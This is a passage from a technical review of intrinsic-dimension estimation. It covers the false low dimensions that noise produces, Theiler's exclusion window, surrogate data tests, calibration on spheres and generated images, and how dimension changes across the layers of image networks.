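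A random walk is certain to return close to its starting point in one and two dimensions, but in three it may never do so. More generally, $1/f^\alpha$ noise is no longer certain to return once the embedding dimension $m$ exceeds $2/(\alpha-1)$. The dimension estimate therefore rises with $m$ up to that value and then levels off, as it would for a real attractor.

Collecting a longer record does not help, because the slowest fluctuation in this kind of noise always lasts about as long as the record. The noise can still be recognised, because in Theiler's formula for the correlation sum, the share of pairs closer than a fixed $r$ falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of points, whereas for an attractor it settles at a constant. The share falls because each point keeps the same few neighbours in time as $N$ grows.

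The roughness of a path is a legitimate quantity, but it does not measure the number of active variables. In *Estimating fractal dimensions*, Datseris, Kottlarz and colleagues (2021) distinguish the dimension of a system's dynamics from the dimension of the graph of a signal against time, and say the two are generally unrelated. A random walk's graph has dimension 1.5 and its path through a high-dimensional space has dimension 2, but the number of active variables has no limit. Theiler advises anyone who wants to measure roughness to estimate $H$ directly.

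The tree-length estimator behind the PH dimension gives $1/H$, the same value as the correlation sum. If $n$ points are drawn at random from a path of $N$ steps that never returns, the shortest tree joins them roughly in order of time. Its links span about $N/n$ steps, so their lengths are proportional to $(N/n)^H$. The total length therefore grows like $n\cdot n^{-H}=n^{1-H}$, and an exponent of $1-H$ corresponds to a dimension of $1/H$. For training trajectories, the counting argument does concern the path itself, so a value of two would not be a mistake there, but a plain random walk would produce it too.

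### Random signals that do return

Noise with a pure $1/f^\alpha$ spectrum wanders ever further from where it started, so a critic could object to looking for an attractor in it. Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise avoids this objection. It is a random walk that is constantly pulled back towards a centre, so it stays within bounds and eventually revisits every neighbourhood. Its spectrum is flat at low frequencies and falls as $1/f^2$ at high ones.

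Short samples of this noise have an apparent dimension of 2, and in long samples the estimate approaches the embedding dimension, which is the correct answer for a random signal. The required length is large. If $\tau$ is the memory of the signal, measured in sampling steps, Theiler finds that the number of points must be far greater than

$$\tau^{m/2}.$$

With a memory of 100 steps, this is 10,000 points for $m=4$ and 100 million for $m=8$. A record can therefore be many times longer than the signal's memory and still give a falsely low value.

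A plateau does not guarantee a correct estimate either. Theiler computed the correlation sum for 16,384 points of $1/f^2$ noise from which he had removed the fastest fluctuations. The curves had a slope equal to the embedding dimension $m$ at the shortest distances, one over a narrow middle range, where the smoothed path looks like a line, and two at large distances. An analyst who looked only at large distances would have found a plateau at two for every large embedding dimension.

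Provenzale, Smith and colleagues (1992), in *Distinguishing between low-dimensional dynamics and randomness in measured time series*, tested two random processes that stay within bounds. One was linear Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise. The other was nonlinear, with random kicks whose size depended on the current value, so the signal had quiet stretches and sudden bursts. Each record had 4,000 points and covered about 15 correlation times, which they considered similar to many records of natural systems. The dimension estimates for both processes had levelled off at about 2.5 by an embedding dimension of eight.

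This is slightly above the 2 that the formula predicts for $\alpha=2$, because the spectra flatten at low frequencies and the signals had begun to return. By Theiler's condition, the linear process would need several billion points for its estimate to come close to eight. The second process was nonlinear but entirely random, so evidence of nonlinearity does not establish a low dimension.

Provenzale and colleagues then made a signal with no smooth memory by adding large jumps, alternately up and down, to white noise at random times. They estimated its dimension as 2.7. Other researchers had seen a similar pattern in the X-ray brightness of the star system Hercules X-1 and had attributed its large fluctuations to low-dimensional chaos.

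### Leaving out pairs that are close in time

Theiler had proposed a remedy in 1986, before the power-law result appeared. If pairs that are close in time cause the false slope, one can leave them out of the count. His review gives the corrected correlation sum, which for $N$ points is

$$\hat C(r)=\frac{2}{(N-W)(N-W+1)}\sum_{j-i\,\ge\, W}\mathbf 1\big[\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert<r\big].$$

The exclusion window $W$ is the smallest time separation, in samples, at which a pair is still included in the sum. Setting $W=1$ restores the original method. The correction discards little data; a window of 250 samples in a record of 4,000 points removes 12 per cent of the pairs.

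Choosing $W$ is difficult. The usual guide is autocorrelation, the correlation between a signal and a delayed copy of itself, but it measures only linear dependence and can fall to zero while other kinds persist. Grassberger recommends using a generous upper limit for the correlation time. He also describes a simple test that plots all pairs of points closer than $r$ against their separation in time. If the pairs cluster at small separations, the points are close in space because they are close in time. He considers ordinary tests of whether a signal's statistics are stable less useful here, because they respond to the bulk of the data, while the dimension depends on a tiny fraction of close pairs.

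Provenzale and colleagues turned this idea into the space-time separation plot. For each separation in time, the plot shows the distances within which 1, 10, 50, 90 and 99 per cent of pairs of points lie. In the Lorenz system these curves rise at first, because points drift apart, and then oscillate around a stable level. $W$ should be at least as large as the time separation at which the rise ends. Provenzale and colleagues found that the memory lasted surprisingly long even in this simple system. For power-law noise the curves never level off, so no window is large enough.

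In that case the window has to exclude every pair, so the output is what Theiler calls "a plea for more data" instead of a false dimension.

Excluding pairs does not remove every effect of dense sampling. If the 100th and 900th points are close, the 101st and 901st probably are too. The close pairs are therefore not all independent, so the statistical error is larger than their number implies.

Some current applications do not use a window to exclude pairs of nearby points. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, represent each position in a text as a point whose coordinates are the logarithms of a language model's next-word probabilities. Their correlation sum counts all pairs of positions, including adjacent ones. They report a dimension of about 6.5 for encyclopedia articles and above ten for text with its words shuffled. They regard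 closeness between nearby positions as part of the structure of language, because it marks words that one could skip with little effect on what follows. Still, the estimate of 6.5 may reflect both short-range memory and recurrence over longer stretches. Shuffling destroys both, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

### Surrogate data

Using a window requires an estimate of the memory time. A surrogate data test instead checks only whether a random signal with the same memory would have given the same dimension.

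1. Split the record into waves with a Fourier transform.
2. Keep the strength of each wave and replace its phase with a random one.
3. Add the waves up again to get a new record.
4. Repeat with new random phases to get five or ten surrogates, and run the same estimator on all of them.

The strengths alone determine the variance and autocorrelation, so the surrogates share these with the original record. Any structure that depends on how the waves line up disappears. Theiler, Eubank and colleagues (1992), in *Testing for nonlinearity in time series*, measure the difference as

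$$S=\frac{|Q-\bar Q_s|}{\sigma_s},$$

where $Q$ is the estimate for the original, and $\bar Q_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the surrogate estimates. If $S$ is small, linear random noise explains the result, and there is no point in estimating a dimension.

Provenzale and colleagues applied this test to their nonlinear random process. The estimates for ten surrogates had a mean of 2.65 and a standard deviation of 0.17, so the original estimate of about 2.5 was within one standard deviation of the mean. For data from the Lorenz system, the original estimate levelled off as the embedding dimension increased, but the surrogate estimates kept rising.

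Theiler and colleagues showed that careless sampling can hide a real attractor in the same way. They used the Mackey–Glass equation, in which the rate of change depends on the value 30 time units earlier. With this delay, its attractor has a dimension of about 3. They first took 4,096 points spaced 0.1 time units apart, a record of only about 14 delays, and counted all pairs. The estimates for the original and its surrogates all levelled off at low values and never differed by more than three standard deviations. They then spaced the same number of points 3 time units apart and excluded pairs less than 100 samples apart. The original now differed widely from its surrogates, and its estimate still levelled off.

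The surrogates also revealed a faulty estimator. The group had measured chaos with a standard method that checks whether nearby states move apart over time. This method often indicated divergence in the surrogate data, even though the underlying linear process brings nearby states together. The group wrote that they might not have noticed the flaw without this test, and they dropped the method from the paper.

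A large $S$ rules out only the null model that produced the surrogates. A nonlinear random process can differ from linear noise in some statistics without being low-dimensional. The recipe also reproduces strongly periodic signals poorly, and it treats the record as if it repeated, so a jump between the last value and the first adds false high frequencies. Theiler and colleagues advise cutting the record so that its ends match, which is impossible if the signal drifts steadily in one direction.

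Two other tests don't require a Fourier transform. The first takes differences between successive values. This leaves the dimension of an attractor almost unchanged, but in Provenzale and colleagues' nonlinear random process it removed the levelling off. The second pools five independent runs. This did not change the estimate for the Lorenz system, but it raised the estimate for the random process, because separate random paths occupy different parts of the space.

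### Can a careful analyst still be misled?

Theiler replied to Provenzale and Osborne that a good algorithm need not mistake a random signal for a low-dimensional one. He advised against estimating a dimension from a record no longer than its dominant period, and recommended excluding pairs that are close in time and running a surrogate test, which power-law noise would fail by construction. This reply is convincing for the correlation sum, and the later experiments do not contradict it, since their misleading values of 2.5 came from counting all pairs. But his approach requires knowing the memory time and having a record much longer than that. Provenzale and colleagues concluded that no simple test can settle the question automatically and that it is necessary to compare several methods.

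The reply also does not apply to every estimator. Datseris and colleagues compared the main methods and routinely included Theiler's window in the correlation sum. A newer method, based on the statistics of a signal's rare close returns, did almost as well as the correlation sum on clean artificial data. But it also gave low dimensions for stock-market prices, which are implausible as the product of a few governing variables, and these results were "significant" under four different checks. They concluded that the method itself cannot justify a claim of low dimension.

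### Five checks

The sampling limits and the behaviour of coloured noise lead to five checks on any estimated dimension.

1. Enough points. The sample has to be large enough to support the reported value at the scale used. This check catches estimates that level off because the close pairs have run out, and neighbour distances so long that the edges of the cloud distort the count.
2. A plateau over scales. The estimate should stay constant over a range of distances or neighbour numbers. This catches measurement noise at short distances and values that depend on the analyst's choice of range. A random walk can pass it.
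3. No pairs that are close only in time. Where the points have an order, as training steps do, the estimator should skip pairs within the memory time. This catches the roughness of a path that has not yet returned to its own neighbourhood. The problem does not arise for representations of unrelated inputs.
4. A comparison with a null model. The same estimator should give a clearly different value for surrogate data or for a simple random process. This catches values that need no hidden structure to explain them.
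5. Calibration on data of known dimension. The estimator should recover the right answer on artificial data with the same number of points and a similar dimension. This catches errors of the estimator itself, such as the underestimates that are common in high dimensions.

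## Tests on data whose dimension is known

Calibration, the last of the five checks, uses data whose dimension the researcher sets in advance, such as points scattered over a ball, a sphere or a curve. In these tests, neighbour-based estimators give values that are too low when the true dimension is high, and far too high when a low-dimensional shape has a little noise in many coordinates.

### Too low in high dimensions

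Schulte and Rügamer drew 20 samples of 5,000 evenly distributed points from balls of each dimension they tested, then ran TwoNN and the MLE on them. Both estimators underestimated the dimension, and by more as the dimension rose. Changing the number of neighbours in the MLE did not remove the bias. Earlier demonstrations mostly used fairly low dimensions, where the bias looks small, but some image models now produce representations with 4,096 coordinates.

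The edge effect makes the estimate too low, and the error grows with dimension. For 5,000 points in a cube, with distance measured by the largest difference in any coordinate, as in Smith's calculation, the slope of the pair count is 8.6 for a true dimension of 10, 28 for 50, 44 for 100 and 169 for 1,000. These slopes are taken at the distance where a point has one neighbour on average. Raising the true dimension tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, therefore raises the estimate only about fourfold.

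*A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 estimators on standard test shapes with dimensions from 1 to 70. Most were accurate up to about six dimensions and gave estimates that were too low beyond that. They improved only slowly as the number of points increased from 625 to 5,000. Two methods that use the angles between neighbours, either alone or together with distances, did much better in high dimensions. One of them, DANCo, compares the data with spheres of known dimension and picks the dimension that matches best, which helps only if the data resemble a sphere.

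Estimators can also overestimate dimension. Binnie and colleagues drew 2,500 points each from a six-dimensional sphere and from the set of rotations of four-dimensional space, which also has six dimensions and is represented in 16 coordinates. As they increased the number of neighbours, the MLE settled below six for the sphere and above six for the rotations. Two clouds of equal dimension and size can get different estimates because their shapes differ. So a difference between the estimates for two layers of a network may not reflect a difference in dimension, although many authors treat their estimates as lower bounds and assume that such differences are still meaningful.

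An analyst's settings can matter even more. Local principal component analysis finds the main directions of the data in each small neighbourhood, and the analyst must choose a rule for how many of them to count as dimensions. On a curved 12-dimensional shape with 5,000 points, eight published rules gave estimates from 11.1 to 23.3. On a 70-dimensional cube, the estimates ranged from 1 to 55. The method looked excellent in the benchmark only because Binnie and colleagues could tune it to the dimension they already knew.

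The PH dimension is so sensitive to small errors in its slope that it can come out negative. For a true dimension of 70, the slope should be 0.986, and a sampling error of 0.015 is enough to raise it above one, which makes the estimate negative.

### Too high when there is noise

Overestimates can be much further from the true dimension. Before estimating the dimension of a small network's representations, Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, ran the estimators on spheres of dimension one to eight. Each test used 500 points in 32 coordinates, with noise of scale 0.05. TwoNN gave 18.7 for the circle, whose dimension is one, and overshot by factors of roughly 2 to 18 across the range. Adly had decided beforehand to reject the estimators if their average error exceeded 50 per cent, and so drew no conclusions from the network's dimension estimates.

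Adly blames the small sample, the curvature of the spheres and the large number of coordinates. The circle suggests that noise is the main cause. A unit circle has a circumference of 6.28, so 500 points lie about 0.013 apart. Over such a gap the circle departs from a straight line by only 0.00002, and 500 points are plenty for a curve, since the random error of TwoNN would be about 4 per cent. But if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 in each coordinate, it moves every point by about

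$$0.05\times\sqrt{32}\approx 0.28,$$

more than twenty times the gap between neighbours.

Two points that start at the same place on the circle end up about 0.4 apart once noise is added, give or take 0.05. This variation is so large that it hardly matters whether two points started 0.01 or 0.1 apart. About thirty points could plausibly become a given point's nearest neighbour, and chance largely decides which one does. TwoNN then measures the dimension of the noise, which is 32, instead of the circle's. It probably gives 18.7 instead of 32 because it underestimates high dimensions.

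Extra coordinates affect the dimension estimates here only because each one adds noise. When Schulte and Rügamer placed a noiseless 50-dimensional ball in spaces with more and more coordinates, the estimates barely changed.

*Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates* (2026) covers the general case of a $d$-dimensional surface with independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $D$ coordinates. The difference between two noise vectors has variance $2\sigma^2$ in every coordinate, so a true distance $r$ becomes roughly $\sqrt{r^2+2D\sigma^2}$. The number of neighbours still grows like $r^d$, and differentiating gives the apparent dimension at that distance:

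$$d\left(1+\frac{2D\sigma^2}{r^2}\right).$$

On the circle, $2D\sigma^2$ is 0.16. At a true distance of 0.4 the apparent dimension is therefore two. Looking 10 per cent further along the circle brings in 10 per cent more neighbours, but the noisy distance grows by only 5 per cent, as it would in a plane. (The formula fails at very short distances, where random differences in the noise scramble the order of the neighbours.)

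Collecting more data shrinks the spacing $r$ between points, which makes the effect of noise worse, as in the noisy plane that Facco and colleagues simulated. Doubling the number of points quadruples the noise term for a curve and raises it by 15 per cent for a ten-dimensional surface. The effect depends on the size of the noise relative to the spacing, and *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) sets the noise in its tests on that basis. Adly's noise of 0.05 is more than thirty times the spacing.

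A trained network adds no measurement noise to its activations, but small variations spread over many coordinates have the same effect. In a layer with 4,096 coordinates, varying each one independently by 0.01 moves a point by 0.64.

Binnie and colleagues found that noise of this kind affected every estimator, most of all on shapes with far fewer dimensions than coordinates. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 markedly changed the results of some methods. The correlation dimension was the most robust. The team chose each method's settings on noise-free data, so a wider neighbourhood might have helped some of the other methods. A few extreme outliers did little harm to most methods.

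Better estimators do not remove the problem of noise. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) introduces one that recovers the dimension of spheres that TwoNN and GRIDE underestimate, but noise raises its estimates about as much as theirs. According to the paper, estimating dimension from noisy data is partly ill-defined, because noise in every coordinate spreads the data through the whole space. The true dimension is then the number of coordinates, which is not the dimension the researcher wants to measure.

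### Looking past the noise

The usual remedy is to use more distant neighbours, since $r$ grows and the noise does not. But the neighbourhood may then become so wide that the shape bends within it. For Adly's circle, the range of distances that avoids both problems is narrow, because the noise separates points by 0.4 and the circle's radius is one. The estimated dimension is about 2 with 64 neighbours and about 1.3 with 130. Allowing for the bend, it never gets closer to one than about 1.3. The estimate is lowest at around 175 neighbours, a third of the sample, and rises to 1.6 by 320 neighbours because the circle curves back on itself.

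An analyst looking for a plateau in the estimates would find one at 1.3, between 130 and 240 neighbours. Rounding gives the correct dimension, 1, but the same relative error on a ten-dimensional surface would give an estimate of 13. If the noise were as large as the radius, no choice of neighbourhood would give the right dimension.

Binnie and colleagues found the same conflict in their tests. On data without noise, the MLE was most accurate with few neighbours, provided they averaged the reciprocals, and its bias grew as they added neighbours. On noisy data, small neighbourhoods tend to produce overestimates.

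Thinning the sample is the other way to reach larger distances, but it leaves too few points here. Only eight points fit on the circle at a spacing of 0.8, and a TwoNN estimate from eight points has a random error of about a third. Some methods instead compute the estimate for subsamples of several sizes and extrapolate to an infinitely large sample. This can reduce the underestimation in clean data, but in noisy data it moves the estimate in the wrong direction, because an infinitely large sample would reveal the dimension of the noise.

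### A correction for the participation ratio

The participation ratio, which measures how many straight directions share a cloud's variance, also depends on sample size, but this bias has a good remedy. In Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, a simple rule describes the bias. If the true ratio is $\gamma$ and the data consist of $P$ inputs and $Q$ recorded neurons, the ordinary estimate is approximately

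$$\left(\frac1P+\frac1Q+\frac1\gamma\right)^{-1}.$$

For a true dimension of 50, 200 inputs and 100 neurons, the rule gives an estimate of 29. It assumes that the activations have similar overall size across inputs and across neurons, and that the true dimension, the number of inputs and the number of neurons are all large.

The denominator of the ratio is an average of squared overlaps between pairs of inputs. The bias arises because the ordinary calculation also pairs each input with itself, and these complete overlaps make the denominator too large and the ratio too small. Chun and colleagues average only over distinct inputs and distinct neurons. This makes the numerator and the denominator unbiased, though dividing one by the other still introduces a small error. On artificial data with a true value of 50, the corrected estimate stayed near 50 over a wide range of sample sizes.

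They also applied it to Llama 3, a language model, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With only a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate was much too low in every layer, though it still rose and fell across the layers in the same pattern. The corrected version showed finer detail in that pattern.

Noise needs a second correction, which requires recording every input twice. Multiplying the activations from one recording by those from the other makes independent noise average out to zero. Neuroscientists can repeat a stimulus, but a trained network normally returns identical activations for the same input. To treat some of the variation as noise, a researcher would need two versions of each input, such as two paraphrases of a sentence, and would have to argue that the differences between them are irrelevant.

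Even without bias, the participation ratio of a circle is two, although the circle's dimension is one. Chun and colleagues therefore also offer a local version, which uses only the points within a small ball around each point. On noisy artificial data with a curved shape, its estimate approached the true dimension as they shrank the ball, whereas TwoNN's estimate was far too high. Each ball must contain at least four points, and the method compares all pairs of points, so the computation grows with the square of the sample size.

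### Images with a known number of variables

Spheres and cubes are much simpler than photographs, so Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, calibrated their estimates on images from BigGAN, a network that turns a list of 128 random numbers into a realistic image. They let only a few of the numbers vary and set the rest to zero. If eight numbers vary, the set of images has at most eight dimensions, because the network's operations cannot add any.

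They generated 10,000 images of basenjis, a breed of dog, for each setting, and ran the MLE with various numbers of neighbours $k$.

| Numbers free to vary | $k=3$ | $k=5$ | $k=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 6.1 | 9.3 | 11.8 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 15.7 | 19.0 |
| 32 | 16.0 | 23.5 | 27.9 |
| 64 | 20.0 | 28.7 | 31.9 |
| 128 | 20.0 | 28.5 | 31.3 |

The estimates at first rise with the true limit on dimension, which is the main evidence that the method works on images. But with 20 neighbours it gives 11.8 for images that cannot have more than eight dimensions, and its estimates do not distinguish 64 variables from 128. The estimates may level off partly because the generator does not make full use of its inputs. For pictures of coffee, the estimates stayed below the limit of ten, and Pope and colleagues suspected that these images have fewer than ten dimensions.

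They attribute the rise with $k$ to the known tendency of large neighbourhoods to overestimate. But most of the rise disappears when each estimate is divided by $(k-2)/(k-1)$, which is 0.5 for $k=3$, 0.75 for $k=5$ and 0.95 for $k=20$. The row for 16 variables then becomes 21.0, 20.9 and 20.1. Dividing the sum of logarithms by $k-2$ instead of $k-1$ would introduce this factor. Levina and Bickel suggested $k-2$ for a plain average over points, but Pope and colleagues averaged reciprocals, and then $k-2$ makes the result too low. Their printed formula has $k-1$, so the discrepancy probably comes from the computation. After rescaling, the estimate for eight variables is about 12 at every $k$ in the table, which is about 50% above the maximum possible.

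Pope and colleagues then estimated the dimension of standard image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains house numbers, and the other three contain photographs of objects and animals. The number of coordinates is the number of pixels times the number of colour channels. The accuracies are the best published at the time.

| Collection | Coordinates | MLE, $k=3$ | MLE, $k=20$ | TwoNN | Accuracy (%) |
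|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 | 13 | 15 | 99.84 |
| SVHN | 3,072 | 9 | 19 | 7 | 99.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 11 | 23 | 9 | 93.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 | 26 | 11 | 99.37 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 | 43 | not reported | 88.55 |

Images have far fewer dimensions than pixels under any plausible correction. Rescaling by the factor above changes ImageNet's range from 26–43 to about 45–52. The true value could be several times higher if the estimates are too low, but it would still be a tiny fraction of the 150,528 pixel values in an image.

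The ranking of the collections is less secure. TwoNN estimates a higher dimension for handwritten digits than for photographs. Pope and colleagues rejected TwoNN partly for this reason and partly because it severely overestimated the dimension of generated images, whose maximum dimension they knew. The second reason is better, because the first uses the expected answer to choose the method. They also write that the ranking by MLE does not depend on $k$, but in their own figures CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, is below CIFAR-100 at $k=3$ (9 against 11) and above it at $k=20$ (26 against 23).

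In another test, random noise added to CIFAR-10 images set a known lower limit on the dimension of the data. As the number of independent noise dimensions increased from 256 to 2,560, the estimate at $k=5$ rose from 28 to 197. The estimates were in the right order but 9 to 14 times below that limit.

### Dimension, pixels and the number of examples

Models tend to be less accurate on datasets with a higher estimated dimension, but this correlation has many possible causes. ImageNet's photographs fall into a thousand categories and MNIST's digits into ten, so ImageNet is harder for reasons unrelated to dimension. CIFAR-100 has a lower estimated dimension than CIFAR-10, yet models are less accurate on it, presumably because it has ten times as many categories.

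Pope and colleagues used the generator to change the dimension of the data while keeping the task fixed. They made images of basenjis and beagles, all 32 pixels wide, with 16, 32, 64 or 128 of the generator's input numbers free to vary. For each setting, they trained the same kind of network to tell the two breeds apart, using larger and larger sets of examples. They trained each time until the network fitted every example, then measured its error on 1,700 new images. The more numbers were free to vary, the more examples the network needed to reach a given error.

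They then resized the images to widths from 16 to 256 pixels while keeping 128 numbers free. The number of examples needed hardly changed, although the largest images have 256 times as many coordinates as the smallest.

This experiment supports a stronger conclusion than the correlation does. The researchers set the dimension themselves, so differences between collections cannot explain the result. They also knew the upper limit on the dimension from how they constructed the data, so the result does not depend on a biased estimator.

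Freeing more numbers also makes the images more varied, which leaves another possible explanation for the result. With 16 free numbers, all the basenjis look like slight variations on one average basenji, while with 128 they differ in pose, background and lighting. More varied dogs are probably harder to tell apart whatever their dimension. An experiment could separate the two explanations by holding the total variation constant as the dimension rises. The pixel test enlarged images by copying pixels, which adds coordinates but no new information, so it shows that redundant coordinates are harmless but does not measure the effect of extra detail.

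On real images the pattern was similar but weaker. Pope and colleagues trained networks to separate pairs of categories from MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, all resized to 32 pixels. Datasets with a higher estimated dimension generally needed more examples, but some learning curves crossed when the training sets were small, and SVHN and CIFAR-10 differed less than their estimates suggested. They concluded that dimension is not the only property that affects learning. The noisy CIFAR-10 images also needed more examples as the dimension of the noise increased, but noise makes images harder to recognise whatever its dimension.

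Later work has refined this result more than challenged it. Nicholas Konz and Maciej Mazurowski reported in 2024 that error on new data rises with estimated dimension for both medical scans and ordinary photographs, but much more steeply for the scans. They attribute part of the difference to how similar scans with different diagnoses can look. The number of examples needed at a given dimension therefore depends on the kind of image.

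A collection of images may not have a single dimension. Schulte and Rügamer cite a 2023 study by Brown and colleagues, who found that images of different categories seem to lie on separate surfaces and that the estimated dimension varies by category. A single estimate for the whole collection is then an average, which may not match the dimension of any category. If half the images lie on a surface of dimension 10 and half on one of dimension 30, the MLE with averaged reciprocals gives 15.

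## Dimension across the layers of image networks

A network that classifies photographs computes a new representation of each one at every layer. In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) measured the dimension of these representations and reported that it rises in the early layers and falls in the later ones. They also reported that networks with a lower dimension in the last hidden layer, just before the output, make fewer errors on new images. Each finding needs its own evidence, because all trained networks could show the same rise and fall regardless of how well they generalize.

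### The rise and fall

Ansuini and colleagues studied 14 convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. All were already trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, eight versions of VGG, and five ResNets with 18 to 152 layers. They chose seven large ImageNet categories, mostly dog breeds, with 500 photographs each. For each category they ran TwoNN on 450 photographs at a time, then averaged the seven results.

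In the VGG networks and ResNets, the average dimension rose to between 100 and 120 about a third of the way through, then fell to around ten at the output. AlexNet's rise was smaller, and a small network trained on MNIST digits showed no rise. The researchers expected a value near ten at the output, because telling 1,000 categories apart with yes-or-no features takes at least $\log_2 1000\approx 10$ features. An efficient code would have about that dimension, but it is not a strict minimum, since a thousand separate points can also lie along a single curve.

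A layer computes its representations from those of the previous layer, so it cannot add true dimensions, and the measured rise needs another explanation. Ansuini and colleagues found one by brightening each MNIST image by a random amount, the same for every pixel in the image, which stretched the cloud of images along one direction. The estimated dimension of the images fell from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on them still classified 98 per cent correctly, but the estimated dimension now rose and then fell across its layers, which it had not done with the original images.

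*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes the same effect in general terms. If one coordinate of a surface is multiplied by a large factor, a finite sample looks one-dimensional because distances along that coordinate are much larger than those along the others. A layer that shrinks the stretched coordinate makes the other dimensions detectable, and the estimate rises. On the paper's artificial data, the estimated dimension fell steadily with depth, without first rising.

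Training accounts for only part of the profile, since some of the rise can come from a network's design. Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, trained one network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. They estimated local dimension with TwoNN's approach. For global dimension, they measured distances along a graph of neighbouring points and took the dimension of the sphere whose distances matched best. Both estimates rose and then fell across the layers of the trained networks. But the ResNet's local dimension rose almost steadily with depth even before training, whereas Ansuini and colleagues found a flat profile in an untrained VGG-16, including on CIFAR-10.

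The two groups agree that training lowers the local dimension of the last layers, but the global estimate for the ResNet was higher after training at every layer. Ansuini and colleagues also trained their MNIST network on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorize. The dimension then grew in the second half of the network and almost reached the maximum possible at the output. This suggests that the fall in the last layers depends on the labels following a learnable rule, although they tested this on only one small network.

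Recanatesi and colleagues attribute the fall to the noise in training. Each update uses a small batch of examples, so the weights jitter. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the last hidden activations $h_j$, and each weight $w_j$ carries independent noise of size $\sigma$. Averaged over the noise, the squared error for a target $y$ is

$$\Big(y-\sum_j w_jh_j\Big)^2+\sigma^2\sum_j h_j^2.$$

The second term penalizes all activity, while the first rewards only activity that the output weights use, so training shrinks the directions that do not help with the task. The penalty acts on the size of the activations, and dimension falls only once the unused directions are small compared with the distances between neighbours. In a seven-layer network, adding extra noise to the weights during training made dimension fall more, as did using smaller batches.

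The dimension profile across layers can differ in networks trained on other tasks. Doimo examined iGPT, which learns to generate images without category labels. Its dimension reaches a minimum in the middle of the network, which is also where neighbouring images tend to belong to the same category.

### Final-layer dimension and test error

Ansuini and colleagues drew about 2,000 training images from all 1,000 ImageNet categories and estimated the intrinsic dimension of the last hidden layer in 14 networks. It ranged from about 12 for the deepest ResNet to about 25 for AlexNet. The estimates correlated with top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct category is not among the network's five best guesses. The correlation was 0.94 across all 14 networks and 0.99 among the five ResNets.

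The networks belong to three families, so they are not independent. If they were, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the first figure would be about 0.82 to 0.98. The ResNets differ mainly in depth, so any quantity that changes steadily with depth would correlate strongly with their error.

A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of the paper asked whether the correlation also holds among copies of one network that start from different random weights. Ansuini and colleagues trained 50 copies of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and found a correlation of −0.003 between dimension and accuracy. Final-layer dimension therefore gave no help in choosing among the copies, although it did distinguish a ResNet from AlexNet. They attribute the missing correlation to the small differences in accuracy between the copies, which is plausible because a narrow range of accuracies can hide a real relationship. They concluded that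 the differences among well-trained networks come mostly from architecture.

Test error also differs from the generalization gap. Ansuini and colleagues did not report how well the 14 networks fitted their training images, so a network with a lower dimension may simply be better on both training and test images.

Another possible explanation is class separation, meaning how tightly a network groups images of the same category and how far apart it keeps the groups. Each estimate used 1,800 images from 1,000 categories, so about 30 per cent of the images had exactly one other image from their category in the sample. A good classifier places the two images close together and all others further away. The second neighbour is then much more distant than the first, so TwoNN gives a low estimate of dimension.

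The effect could be large. In twenty dimensions, the second neighbour is on average about 5 per cent further away than the first. If it were 16 per cent further away for those 30 per cent of images, the maximum likelihood version of TwoNN would give 12.5 instead of 20, a difference of more than half the range among the 14 networks. One result counts against so large an effect, because the estimate for VGG-16's last hidden layer stayed stable when Ansuini and colleagues varied the sample size, even though a larger sample gives each image more neighbours of its own category. They did not report the same test for the other networks.

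Recanatesi and colleagues argued that compression is linked to generalization but did not measure the link, though researchers often cite them for it. They relied on the usual argument that low-dimensional data require fewer examples, and they knew of no formal proof connecting the dimension of representations to generalization. In one of their results, doubling the width of the Fashion-MNIST network's layers raised its accuracy by 2.1 per cent but left the dimension of its representations almost unchanged.

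### Changing the regularization

In *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022) ran a better test of generalization. They trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, varying only the regularization, which discourages a network from memorizing its training data. They tried 25 strengths of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and 16 of dropout, which switches off random activations during training. Every network classified all its training images correctly, so any difference in accuracy on new images was a difference in the generalization gap.

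Stronger regularization lowered the dimension of the last layer throughout the range, but accuracy on new images rose at first and then fell. Because of the initial rise, lower dimension went with better generalization across the whole set of networks. A user who picked the network with the lowest dimension, however, would have picked one with far too much regularization.

The peak in estimated dimension, near the input, also dropped quickly once regularization became excessive. Brown and colleagues therefore propose the ratio of the peak dimension to the last-layer dimension, which tracked accuracy more closely. They explain that good networks extract varied features early and simplify them later. But the ratio depends on the peak, where estimates are least reliable, and they acknowledge that true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. They treat TwoNN's output as a measure of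 complexity whose trends matter more than its values. Regularization also changes both dimension and accuracy directly, so the correlation between them does not show that one causes the other.

They also studied small transformers, the type of network behind language models, which can memorize a table of divisions in modular arithmetic and much later suddenly learn to answer new cases. This delayed jump in accuracy is known as grokking. Across 16 such training runs, the last-layer dimension dropped when accuracy on new cases jumped. The lowest dimension averaged 8.5 in the runs that learned the rule and 16.2 in those that did not. The drop came at the same time as the jump, so it gives no early warning, and in some runs the dimension first rose sharply.

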